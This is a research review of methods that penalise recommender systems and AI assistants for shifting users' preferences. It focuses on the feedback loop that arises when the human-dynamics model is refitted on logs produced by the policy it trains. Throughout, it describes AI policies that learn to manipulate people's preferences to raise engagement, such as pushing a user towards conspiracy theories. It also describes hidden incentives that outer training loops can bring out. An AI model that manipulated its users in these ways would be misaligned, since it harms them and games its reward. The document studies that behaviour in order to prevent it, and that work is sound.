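# Retraining a model of human preference change on data shaped by the AI policy that uses it

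## What is the feedback loop, and which objectives does it affect?

A recommender system is software that chooses which articles, videos or products each person sees. These choices have some influence on what people come to like. Several research groups have proposed training such systems, and AI assistants more generally, with a penalty for changing people's preferences. Computing the penalty requires a model that predicts how preferences change, and the data for that model come from people who are already using the system. This creates a feedback loop in which errors in the model can affect the data that should correct them.

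The operator of a news app might worry that its recommender pushes readers towards one political camp, because committed partisans click more, and so deduct points in training whenever the recommender changes readers' political interests. The operator can't observe those interests directly, so it fits a model that infers them from clicks and predicts how they will change when readers see a given set of articles. Every month the operator retrains this model on the latest clicks, but those clicks come from readers whose front pages were chosen by a recommender trained against the previous month's model. If that model missed that crime stories slowly harden readers' views on immigration, the recommender received no penalty for showing many crime stories, and the new clicks may either expose the mistake or hide it.

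The recommender's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick articles, given what a reader has seen and clicked so far. A reader's *preferences* are the values they currently attach to different kinds of content. The *human-dynamics model* predicts how preferences and choices change in response to the policy, and the *interaction log* records what each person saw and did. To *refit* the model is to train it again on newer logs. An *anti-manipulation objective* is a training objective that removes or penalises the reward from shifting preferences.

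### Why long-run engagement rewards changing people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a person's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, one for each feature of the content. An item of content is a list $x_t$ of the same length, and the engagement it produces is the dot product $x_t \cdot u_t$, which is high when the item has a lot of what the person likes. At each step, the policy assembles a slate (a short list of items), the person picks one item, and the person's internal state changes.

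Some preferences are easier for a recommender to serve, because its catalogue may hold more content for them or because strong tastes may produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. A policy trained only on the next click has to work with the reader's current preferences, but a policy trained on a year of clicks can score higher by shifting readers towards tastes that produce more clicks. Ordinary training will find such policies even if nobody intends it.

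*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates doing nothing at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposures at 100 each. Over two steps, influencing Bob gives a total reward of −100 + 100 = 0, against 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap widens with each further step. The paper also proves a more general result for simple deterministic problems where a person has two possible reward functions and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change.

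Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy, because clickbait is rewarded within a single step and because retraining can lengthen a horizon that looks short. A common design predicts some long-term metric for each candidate item, such as watch time over the whole session, and shows the item with the highest prediction. When the operator deploys this design, logs the results and retrains the predictor on them, each round amounts to one step of policy improvement, a standard method for finding the best long-run policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the rounds converge on that policy. Real predictions are noisy and real audiences change, so the effect is probably weaker in practice, but according to the 2024 paper, there was no known measurement of how much weaker.

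### Why no single reward is the right one

Bob's case also shows why the operator cannot just write down a better reward. The 2024 framework, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, extends the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions by letting the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which the AI's actions can change. Bob currently wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them. No policy is optimal by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world does not remove the ambiguity, since someone still has to decide which Bob's ratings count at each step.

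Intuitively, the original Bob's preferences are the ones that count, but that intuition doesn't carry over to another example in the same paper with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while tired, but once energised she is glad of them and would want them even when tired. Many people will side with the energised Diana. The two problems are mathematically identical, so no general formula can give the intuitive answer in both.

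### The penalised objective

The 2022 proposal hedges between several answers. It trains the policy to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_t \left[\; x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; \nu_1\, (x_t \cdot u_0) \;+\; \nu_2\, (x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}) \;\right]$$

The first term is engagement, which values the item the person picked under this policy by their current preferences, including any changes the policy has caused. The second values the same item by the preferences the person started with. The third values it by the preferences the person would have had at time $t$ if a random recommender had chosen every slate. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count. In the paper's experiments, all three terms count equally.

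According to the 2024 analysis, each term has a weakness when used alone. Using current preferences rewards the system for influencing people, as with Bob. Using initial preferences can lock people into old tastes. Using preferences under a do-nothing or random baseline gives up the chance that the system might help someone develop better than they otherwise would have. Adding the three terms together reduces the harm from each weakness but doesn't remove any of them.

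The formula contains penalties even though it has no minus sign. Carroll and colleagues start from plain engagement and subtract two "distances", each of which is the amount by which the picked items score higher under the induced preferences than under the reference preferences. Collecting terms and rescaling gives the sum above, provided the two penalty weights add up to less than one. Equal weights in the final formula correspond to penalty weights of one third each. The term "distance" is loose, because the quantity can be negative and registers a shift only along features of the items the person picked. If a reader's views on taxation change a lot while the reader picks only football stories, this objective does not penalize the change.

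To illustrate the terms, consider a reader who chooses between local news and partisan commentary. The entries are invented numbers for the engagement each would produce.

| Preferences used | Local news | Partisan commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Initial | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Under a random recommender | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Partisan commentary scores much higher than local news on current engagement alone, but local news scores higher on all three terms together. If the human-dynamics model wrongly predicts that this reader would have drifted towards partisan commentary anyway, the third row becomes 0.3 and 0.7, and partisan commentary scores higher again, by 1.7 to 1.3. This one wrong estimate cancels the effect of the penalty, even though the penalty is still in the formula.

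The *baseline shift*, which the literature calls the natural preference shift, is the change that would have happened under the random recommender. Ideally, the baseline would be how a person's preferences change when they can access and take in all content and freely choose how to develop. No such data exist, so the 2022 paper uses random slates, which at least remove the influence of the policy's own choices. These slates sample content in proportion to the catalogue. If three quarters of the articles on the app are partisan commentary, then so is three quarters of what the random recommender shows, and some would reasonably object to calling that neutral.

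### Two terms that no log contains

None of the three terms is directly observable, because all of them involve preferences and a log contains only slates and choices. Whether readers click after deployment gives some evidence about the first term. The other two have to come from the human-dynamics model, because initial preferences lie in the past, perhaps before the first logged click, and preferences under a random recommender are counterfactual.

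The model in the 2022 paper is a neural network that takes a person's history of slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. A separate choice model converts preferences and a slate into the probability of each pick, with the odds rising exponentially with engagement. The developer has to assume this choice model because the data do not supply it. Training adjusts the network until its predicted picks match the logged ones. A second network estimates initial preferences from later behaviour, and a third uses those estimates to predict the preferences a different policy would have produced.

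To forecast the effects of an undeployed policy, the developer has the policy choose a slate, samples a simulated person's choice from the model, adds both to that person's history, and repeats. The developer then uses the same simulated people as the training environment for the new policy.

Error first enters in the estimated shift, which is how far the new policy is predicted to change people's preferences. The network learned from histories that older policies produced, and a new policy will produce different ones. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that the network can still estimate the shift well if the logs come from many diverse policies, which they think is likely in practice. They also point out that different preferences can produce the same choices, so a model can predict clicks well and still get the preferences wrong.

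The feedback loop can also affect the estimated baseline, which is how people's preferences would have changed anyway. This estimate is less constrained. The third network starts only from a guess at initial preferences, although other parts of a person's internal state, such as expectations about what the feed will show, also drive change. Earlier policies may have changed the preferences of the people in the logs before logging began. Deploying the new policy also produces no clicks from the same people under a random recommender, so an ordinary refit has little data to check the baseline against.

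### The loop, step by step

1. Fit the human-dynamics model to the existing interaction logs.
2. Optimise the policy against it, using the model both to simulate people and to compute the two reference terms.
3. Deploy the policy to real people.
4. Log what it shows them and what they choose.
5. Refit the model on the new logs, and return to step 2.

Both errors arise in the model and cause harm in step 2, where optimisation favours whatever the model fails to penalise. An influence that the model misses or misjudges is a *blind spot*. If the model underestimates the influence of crime stories, the optimised policy will tend to show more of them than it would under an accurate model. This might help correct the error, since step 4 then collects plenty of data on crime stories. But it might equally leave the log with no comparable readers who saw few of them, making it impossible to distinguish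 the effect of the stories from a change that would have happened anyway. In their experiments on simulated people, Carroll and colleagues trained policies against a model that was fitted only once.

Cycles of this kind are common outside anti-manipulation research. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop whose recommender retrains periodically on purchases that its suggestions influenced. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a platform retrains a generative model on the outputs users pick, while their preferences drift towards the outputs they see. Measurements on live systems are harder to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live video recommender that its operators retrained continuously. One change to its learning rule raised watch time by 0.85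 percent, but the experiments did not isolate any effect of recommendations on users' later state.

Refitting also has a limit that better data would not remove. Suppose the loop has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. When the operator asks him again what he wants, he may sincerely ask for more of the same, as Carroll and colleagues observe about periodic retraining of reward models. The refitted model would then describe Bob correctly. If the operator also resets "initial preferences" to his current ones, the second term of the objective starts to discourage undoing the change it was meant to prevent.

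### What can change between two refits

This month's log can differ from last month's for three reasons: the policy showed different things, people responded differently to the same things, or the people themselves changed. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides a convenient notation for distinguishing them. It treats the AI system and each user as connected dynamical systems, with the AI's outputs as the user's inputs. One equation gives the user's observed behaviour from the current input and internal state, and another updates that internal state.

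The paper's toy example models boredom. A viewer's watch time is the quality of the video multiplied by the viewer's attention span, and each new attention span is half the old one plus the quality of the latest video. With quality held at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the recommender then drops quality to 0.5, watch time immediately falls from 2 to 1, only because the video is worse. It then keeps falling, through 0.75 and 0.625 towards 0.5, while the recommendations stay the same, because the viewer's attention span is shrinking. A model that ignored the viewer's internal state would attribute the whole decline to video quality and mispredict what happens when quality recovers.

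A change in how people respond is the easiest of the three to mistake for something else. Suppose the news app moves political stories to the top of the screen and readers click on them more, though their interests have not changed. The 2022 method assumes a fixed choice model, so the refitted human-dynamics model may well show a shift in interests towards politics. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) represents how the interface presents the AI's actions as a separate variable from the actions themselves, because designers and institutions control the interface and the trained policy does not.

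### Other objectives with the same dependence

Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit called bounded influence. It caps the gap between a person's expected preferences under the policy and under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total over time. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. Both sets of expected preferences are forecasts, and they write that preference evolution "must be learned rather than assumed" but give no procedure for learning it. Comparing averages can also hide large changes. If preferences are points on a scale, a policy with an even chance of pushing a person far in one direction or equally far in the other can show no gap.

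*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) targets the policy's incentive to shift preferences instead of the size of the shift. Its objective credits the policy only with reward that does not flow through its effect on preferences. To compute this, the developer replaces the person's actual preferences with those that would have arisen under some default. The most principled default is a trusted policy, which the developer must simulate. A cruder one is a rule for how preferences evolve on their own. Either way, the default preferences come from a model of human preference change, which the feedback loop can corrupt.

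Beyond a single time step, even experiments on real people cannot determine the value of this objective. A good recommendation today may make a reader more loyal to the app. Loyalty leads to later clicks, which the objective should count, but it also leads to more reading, which changes preferences, and the objective should ignore clicks gained that way. Separating the two effects would require the same reader to be loyal when we count the direct clicks but not loyal when we work out how their preferences change. Farquhar and colleagues note that the objective can be computed under extra assumptions that a simulator can satisfy, but whoever builds the simulator must then supply those assumptions.

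Their simplest variant freezes preferences at their starting values. It needs no forecast of a baseline, so that part of the loop doesn't affect it, though the developer must still have recorded or inferred those values. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it only where preferences would have changed little anyway, a hard condition to meet for a news reader followed over several years.

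## Has penalising preference shifts been tested beyond one round of training?

Penalising preference shifts has apparently not been tested beyond one round of training. The closest test is the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, which covers a single round. Its results are still relevant to later rounds, because the researchers knew the simulated people's true preferences and could check the learned model's estimates against them term by term.

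### The simulated people

In the simulation, preferences and content are directions on a circle. Engagement is 1 when an item points the same way as a person's preferences, 0 when it is at right angles to them, and −1 when it points the opposite way. A slate is a mixture of content centred on some direction, except the random baseline's, which spreads content evenly around the circle.

Everyone starts with preferences near 130°. People expect future slates to resemble the most common content in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that those slates would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. People with preferences near 270° pick more predictably than people near 80°, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Under random slates most people drift towards 80°, but a policy trained for long-run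 engagement gains by moving them to 270°. The researchers built in this incentive deliberately and caution that not every real platform will have it.

### Results with the true dynamics

In the first set of runs, the policies trained directly on the simulated people, and the researchers computed all three terms of the objective from the true dynamics. These runs tested the objective without error from a learned model.

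The unpenalised long-horizon policy earned 7.49 in engagement over a trajectory. The same picks were worth −0.08 by people's initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences people would have had under random slates, for a total of 6.33 across the three terms. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, but the other two terms rose to 6.21 and 4.57, bringing the total to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30 percent, which most commercial operators would consider substantial.

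The sum is also what the penalised policy was trained to maximise, so a higher sum mostly shows that the training worked. Plots of people's preferences over time are better evidence. The unpenalised policy concentrates people's preferences in one region far from where they started, while the penalised policy leaves them closer to both their starting point and the random baseline.

### Where the learned model went wrong

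A real operator has no access to the true dynamics, so for the second set of runs Carroll and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 ten-step trajectories and used 7,500 to train a small transformer (a neural network for sequences) as the human-dynamics model. They gave the transformer the form of the choice model but not the rule by which preferences change, then trained new policies entirely on people it simulated. The table compares the transformer's estimates for these policies with the true values. The paper's sums differ from the column totals by a few hundredths.

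| Preferences used to value the picks | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Under a random recommender | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked when a learned model replaced the true dynamics. The penalised policy trained with the transformer had a true score of 15.52, not far below the 16.05 of its counterpart trained on the true dynamics, so optimising against the transformer did not lead the policy to exploit any serious flaw in it.

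But the transformer's estimate for the unpenalised policy was more than twice the true figure, and nearly all of that error is in the third row. The transformer predicted that if these people had spent the same time with a random recommender, they would have liked what they were now picking (1.48), when on balance they would have disliked it (−1.83). Its estimate therefore counted much of the policy's influence as natural drift. The same thing happened with the unpenalised policy trained on the true dynamics, whose third term was estimated at 2.05 but was actually −1.09. For the penalised policy in the table, the estimate was off by only 0.02. The baseline estimate was therefore least accurate, and too lenient, for the policies that a penalty is supposed to catch.

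A separate check in the paper's appendix is consistent with this. The network that estimates counterfactual preferences did somewhat worse than the other networks. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is partly because it has to predict the effects of a policy other than the one that produced its data.

They are reassured that the estimates still ranked the penalised policies above the unpenalised ones. That distinction is easy to make, because the true sums were about 16 for the penalised policies and 3 to 6 for the unpenalised ones. The estimates got the order of the two penalised policies wrong, though these were harder to tell apart. The policy trained on the true dynamics was better, by 16.05 to 15.52, but the transformer's estimates favoured the policy trained in its own simulator, by 15.15 to 14.87. This is the comparison that would matter in later rounds of the loop, because the operator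 would mostly be choosing between candidates that all carry the penalty.

### A log of nearly random exposure

The experiment's choice of data also favoured the model. In half of the trajectories, each slate was drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of 72 narrow or broad slates, centred on directions 10° apart. In the other half, the recommender showed the random baseline's slate 80 percent of the time and otherwise drew from the same set. Under the procedure in the appendix, chance alone determined every slate, so a person's clicks had no effect on what they saw next. This was true even of the half that the appendix describes as "goal-directed".

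The baseline slate made up 40 percent of everything shown, and few operators have logs like this. In the second half of the data, the chance of seeing only that slate for all ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so roughly 540 people would have received random slates throughout. Carroll and colleagues present the model's accurate forecast of average drift under random slates as evidence that it generalises to policies absent from its data. This evidence is fairly weak because several hundred people in the log would have received exactly the random policy being forecast.

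The data contained almost no sustained pressure in one direction. In the half with uniformly drawn slates, the chance that all ten of a person's slates were centred within 30° of 270° was (7/36)¹⁰, or about one in 13 million, and that half covered only 5,000 people. A manipulative policy would show people this kind of sequence, and the model could only extrapolate to it from short, accidental runs. This may be why its estimates were worst for the unpenalised policies.

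### What a second log would lack

The policies the researchers trained could choose among only six slates, each centred on a different direction. None of these was the evenly spread baseline slate. If the researchers had deployed the penalised policy to another 10,000 simulated people and refitted the transformer on the resulting log, the baseline slate's share of the data would have dropped from 40 percent to zero. The new log would therefore have contained no direct evidence for the third term of the objective, which was already the least accurate.

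Slates would also no longer be assigned at random. The trained policies can base their choice of slate on a person's earlier choices, so people with different tastes would tend to see different slates. That makes it harder to separate the effect of a slate from the taste that led the policy to show it. The new log would also contain little data on any slate that the first model had marked as harmful, rightly or wrongly.

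In the experiment, people start fresh with preferences near 130°. If the operator kept serving the same people, they would instead start the second round with whatever preferences the first policy had left them.

The operator could avoid some of this by keeping the first log and refitting on both logs. The old random exposures would still inform the baseline as long as people kept responding to content in the same way. This requires a random log, which an operator whose earlier recommenders were all personalised would not have.

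### Training on the next click only

If the weak point is the learned model of how people's preferences change, the simplest design that avoids it is *myopic* training, which counts only the immediate reward. The system has to predict the next click but doesn't have to forecast preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a myopic policy. Without the penalty, it earned 5.71 in engagement and a sum of 9.69, which was better than the unpenalised long-horizon policy's sum of 6.33 but far below the penalised one's 16.05. It shifted people's preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon policy, but less strongly. A myopic policy has no incentive to change preferences, but it shows people whatever engages them now, and in this simulation people come to like what they expect to see. Adding the penalty to the myopic policy raised the sum to 12.90 but made a model of preference change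 necessary again, and the researchers call the resulting behaviour "somewhat arbitrary".

Myopic training also rewards clickbait. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

It can also be hard to keep a system myopic, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive *hidden* when a learner behaves as if it did not exist, and they tested whether incentives stay hidden when the training procedure changes. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point now and takes away a full point on the next turn. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it did.

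The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents then cooperated with their future selves, although each agent's training still counted only the immediate reward. The outer loop compares agents after their earlier moves have taken effect, so it can favour those that happened to cooperate. Large populations and frequent replacement made this more likely. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also failed in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

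Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers a topic increases their interest in it, and readers who like their recommendations come back more often. The recommender learns to predict clicks, and it keeps training on readers its own choices have changed. With the outer loop, its accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, so a weak system could pass a safety check that a stronger one trained the same way would fail.

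Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners among parallel copies of the environment so that no learner benefits from its own past influence. It needs no learned model of human change. It worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. The researchers think it is unsuited to that setting because the separate audiences become less alike over time, and a learner that moves between them may need to behave differently in each.

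The refitting loop can contain an outer loop of the same kind without anyone intending it. An operator who runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is selecting on delayed effects, even if each recommender was trained only to get the next click.

### Removing the incentive with a path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues reused this news environment to test their path-specific objective, which gives a policy no credit for reward it gains by changing preferences. They ran it for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. The outer loop compared recommenders by scoring each one as if readers' preferences had not responded to it. The researchers tried three substitutes for the real preferences: the starting preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a simple rule under which each reader's favourite topic grows a little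 at every step.

All three slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent extra training time, but none stopped it. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because these readers become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to manipulate is enough only where preferences are *stable*, which for Farquhar and colleagues means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

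This is the closest thing to a multi-round test of an anti-manipulation objective, because the recommenders kept learning while their audience changed. But the substitute preferences came from the simulator's own rules, so there was no model of how readers change that could be wrong or need refitting. Outside a simulator, every version except the one with fixed preferences would need such a model, whether learned or assumed.

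Even the version with fixed preferences can let changes build up over time. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way round and leaves the person alone. But if a random slip knocks the person into the river, the agent then uses the short path. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as sensible adaptation, which it is for an isolated accident. But a news recommender has side effects on its readers all the time, and if each refit treats their current tastes as the new baseline, the next policy can exploit every change so far.

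### Experiments with several rounds

No published experiment from 2023 to 2026 seems to have refitted a human-dynamics model on logs from a policy trained to avoid shifting preferences. Few researchers have learned such a model from data at all. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) reviews the field and names two works that do. One is the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, and the other is mainly about shifts with external causes.

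Several studies run a loop for many rounds but update a different part of the system. In the largest, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues used a language model to simulate up to 20,000 shoppers over 15 cycles, and retrained the recommender on the new choices after each cycle. The shoppers' written preference profiles change as they pick items, although each profile stays anchored to a real purchase history. The study compares types of recommender by how much they narrow what people see. It does not retrain a separate model of how the shoppers change.

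*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* updates its choice model along with the recommender at the end of every period, but that model generates the simulated shoppers' behaviour and is not an operator's estimate of it. *Performative Recommendation* (2023) retrains a system each round on reactions to its previous version, but the reactions come from content creators who alter their items. In the simulated-user experiment of *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a language model learns continuously from feedback while a second, frozen language model plays the user, so the user never changes between updates.

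Yang and colleagues point out that multi-cycle studies on real people are hard to run and reproduce, because the algorithms under test keep changing the environment that produces the data. This doesn't explain the lack of a simulated test, since each policy in the 2022 experiment took less than 30 minutes to train on a laptop. A second round would mean logging the penalised policy's interactions with new simulated people, refitting the transformer, training another policy and checking whether the estimated baseline had moved towards or away from the true one.

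## What goes wrong when a recommender learns from its own logs?

In the log that Carroll and colleagues used, the items each person saw were chosen at random. In the log of a working recommender, a person's tastes influence both which items they pick and, because the recommender learns from earlier picks, which items they are offered. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call such data algorithmically confounded, meaning that the logged behaviour mixes what people prefer with what the deployed system showed them. Algorithmic confounding can cause serious errors even if nobody's preferences change.

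### Clicks can change while tastes stay the same

Suppose a reader of the news app likes two kinds of article, A and B, equally. In January each front page has five of each in random order, and half of the reader's clicks go to A. In February the recommender fills nine of the ten places with A, and the share of clicks on A rises to 90 percent, although the reader still likes A and B equally.

A model fitted only to clicks will estimate that the reader liked both kinds equally in January and preferred A by nine to one in February, which looks like a large preference shift. A model that conditions on the slate, as the 2022 method does, avoids this mistake. It compares the odds of a click on A with the odds of finding A on the page. Both are nine to one, so it estimates that the reader likes both kinds equally.

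But this only works if the choice model is right. People click more on items near the top of a list, an effect called *position bias*. Chaney and colleagues approximate it by giving the item in position $n$ a weight of $n^{-0.8}$, so the second item has 57 percent of the first item's weight and the tenth has 16 percent. The table applies these weights to the example, assuming the chance of a click is proportional to the weight. The last three columns give three models' estimates of how many times more the reader likes A than B, when the true ratio is always 1.

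| Front page | Clicks on A | Model ignores the slate | Model counts the slate | Model counts slate and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A and 5 B, random order | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 A and 1 B, random order | 90% | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 A and 1 B, B last | 95.6% | 21.5 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 9 A and 1 B, B first | 72% | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1 |

A model that accounts for which items were on the slate but not their positions will make the reader seem to prefer A by 2.4 to 1 when B is at the bottom, and B by about 3.5 to 1 when B is at the top. Real recommenders put the items they predict a person will like at the top. If the recommender wrongly predicts that this reader prefers A, it will move B down the page, and the clicks will then seem to confirm the prediction. Refitting the same faulty choice model to those clicks would make the error look better supported.

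This false shift can distort an anti-manipulation objective in either direction. If the human-dynamics model attributes the shift to the policy, the objective penalizes the policy for a change that never happened. If the model treats the shift as natural drift, the penalty weakens, as in the earlier example of partisan commentary.

Even a correct choice model learns less per click from a lopsided slate. The information one click gives about the reader's relative liking for A and B is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the click goes to A. This is 0.25 for the January pages and 0.09 for the February pages in random order, so the operator needs almost three times as many clicks in February for an equally precise estimate. If A's share of clicks rises to 99 percent, the operator needs about 25 times as many as in January, and if the page contains only A, the clicks give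 no information about relative liking.

### Simulated people with fixed preferences

Chaney and colleagues studied the effects of confounding on simulated users whose preferences stay fixed, so preference change cannot explain any harm in their results. Each simulation has 100 users with preferences over 20 attributes. An item's utility to a user depends on how well its attributes match those preferences, and users can judge most of this utility in advance. At each step, ten new items arrive, and every user picks one item they have not picked before. Users multiply the utility they foresee by a weight based on the item's position in the recommender's list, then pick the item with the highest result. The recommender therefore influences them only through the order of the list.

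The study compares six recommenders. The popularity recommender ranks items by how many people have picked them. Content filtering matches item tags to a profile of the user, and social filtering uses what the user's contacts picked. Matrix factorisation infers hidden tastes and item attributes from users' picks alone. The other two are benchmarks. One recommends items at random, and the "ideal" one ranks items by their true utility to each user.

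To see what retraining does, the researchers ran two schedules. In one, they gathered data for 50 steps without a trained recommender, trained each algorithm once and observed another 50 steps. In the other, they gathered data for ten steps, then retrained at each of the remaining 90 on all the data so far. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. The paper gives the length of a simulation as 1,000 intervals, which is probably a slip. Both schedules add up to 100 steps, and ten new items per step makes 1,000 items. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a simulation tool and replicates the study with it, uses 100 steps.

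Retraining did not help every algorithm. Matrix factorisation gave users more total utility than random recommendations when it was trained once, but less when it was retrained at every step. The popularity recommender also did worse than random under repeated retraining, while content and social filtering did better. Chaney and colleagues suggest that tags and social networks give these two algorithms a more stable basis than the picks. However, the simulation favoured them by deriving the tags from the items' true attributes and the social network from similarities in users' true preferences, information a real operator would not have.

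Repeated retraining also made users behave more alike. To measure this, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar. They calculated each pair's *Jaccard index*, which is the number of items both users had picked divided by the number that at least one of them had picked. They compared it with the same pair's index under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent.

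After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With retraining at every step, the overlap rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one, and it kept rising without a matching gain in utility. Users who lost the most utility generally had the most excess overlap with their partners. The paper plots these effects as curves and describes their direction in the text, but not their size.

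The replication in *T-RECS* averaged over 400 trials and found a similar pattern, with much more homogenisation under repeated retraining. But the result depended on how the replicators paired users. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that they first paired users by their true preferences, which seemed just as reasonable. The two versions differed by one line of code out of hundreds, but pairing by true preferences reversed part of the result, with matrix factorisation and content filtering making users *less* alike than ideal recommendations did.

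These findings may be compatible. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, all the non-random recommenders still increased overlap beyond the ideal level. An imperfect recommender might make users more alike on average by pushing them towards the same items, but not make those with nearly identical tastes more alike, because it fails to give them the same good recommendations.

The mere fact that behaviour converged matters more for a human-dynamics model. An analyst who inferred preferences from these picks without accounting for list order could easily conclude that people's tastes had converged, even though the setup ensured that they had not.

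### Test data from the same log

The usual way to check a refitted model is to hold back part of the log and see how well the model predicts it. This check can miss confounding completely. In the February example with random order, a model that ignores the slate and the correct model both predict that 90 percent of the held-back clicks will go to A. They get the same score, although the first estimates a nine-to-one preference for A and the second estimates no preference. Their predictions differ only when the slates change. If the app returned to five articles of each kind, the first model would still predict 90 percent, while the correct model would predict 50 percent.

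Held-back data can favour the wrong recommender in a comparison. Chaney and colleagues ran identical communities of users with social filtering and with matrix factorisation, then tested both algorithms on both logs. Each algorithm scored higher on the log it had helped to create, even though social filtering gave users higher true utility in both cases. The researchers warn that public datasets have the same problem. MovieLens, a popular source of film ratings, comes from a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering (predicting a person's tastes from those of similar users), so algorithms of that type will probably do well on it.

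Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, looked for this bias in real ratings. They scored algorithms by nDCG, which is higher when the items a person liked appear nearer the top of the list. On held-back MovieLens ratings, Bayesian personalised ranking narrowly beat weighted matrix factorisation, by 0.373 to 0.369. Its lead in effect came from four popular films, out of more than 3,400, that accounted for about 1 percent of those ratings. Bayesian personalised ranking won by 0.695 to 0.418 on those four films, but lost by 0.339 to 0.350 on the other 99 percent of ratings.

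The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Their textbook example is a kidney-stone treatment that succeeded more often than another treatment on both small and large stones, but less often overall, because doctors used it mainly on the harder cases. The label fits the film ratings only loosely, since each algorithm did better on one of the two groups. A simpler explanation is that nDCG gives most credit for the top of the list. An algorithm that favours popular films will put them there, so these few films count for much more than 1 percent of the score.

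The argument from MovieLens also has a gap, because Jadidinejad and colleagues had no record of what the site showed people. They estimated each film's exposure from its number of ratings, which cannot distinguish a film that the site promoted heavily from one that many people sought out because they liked it. Their evidence from Yahoo's music service is stronger, because some users had also rated randomly chosen songs. Bayesian personalised ranking scored higher than matrix factorisation on the ordinary log (0.270 to 0.266) but lower on the random ratings (0.169 to 0.172). Both differences are small but statistically significant.

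Across 104 model variants, the rankings from the Yahoo log and from the random ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.62, so, ignoring ties, the log put about 81 percent of pairs in the right order. In a smaller dataset of 290 crowdworkers shopping for a coat in a simulated store, the correlation was only 0.20, or about 60 percent of pairs, when guessing would get 50 percent. Ordinary test data are therefore somewhat useful, but how useful depends heavily on the dataset. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) is more optimistic and reports "encouraging results" for current practice, though its evidence comes from simulation.

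An operator choosing between several refitted human-dynamics models would face the same bias. Testing the models on held-out clicks would mostly measure how well each one predicts people's behaviour on the kinds of slate the current policy already shows, not how well it estimates the baseline.

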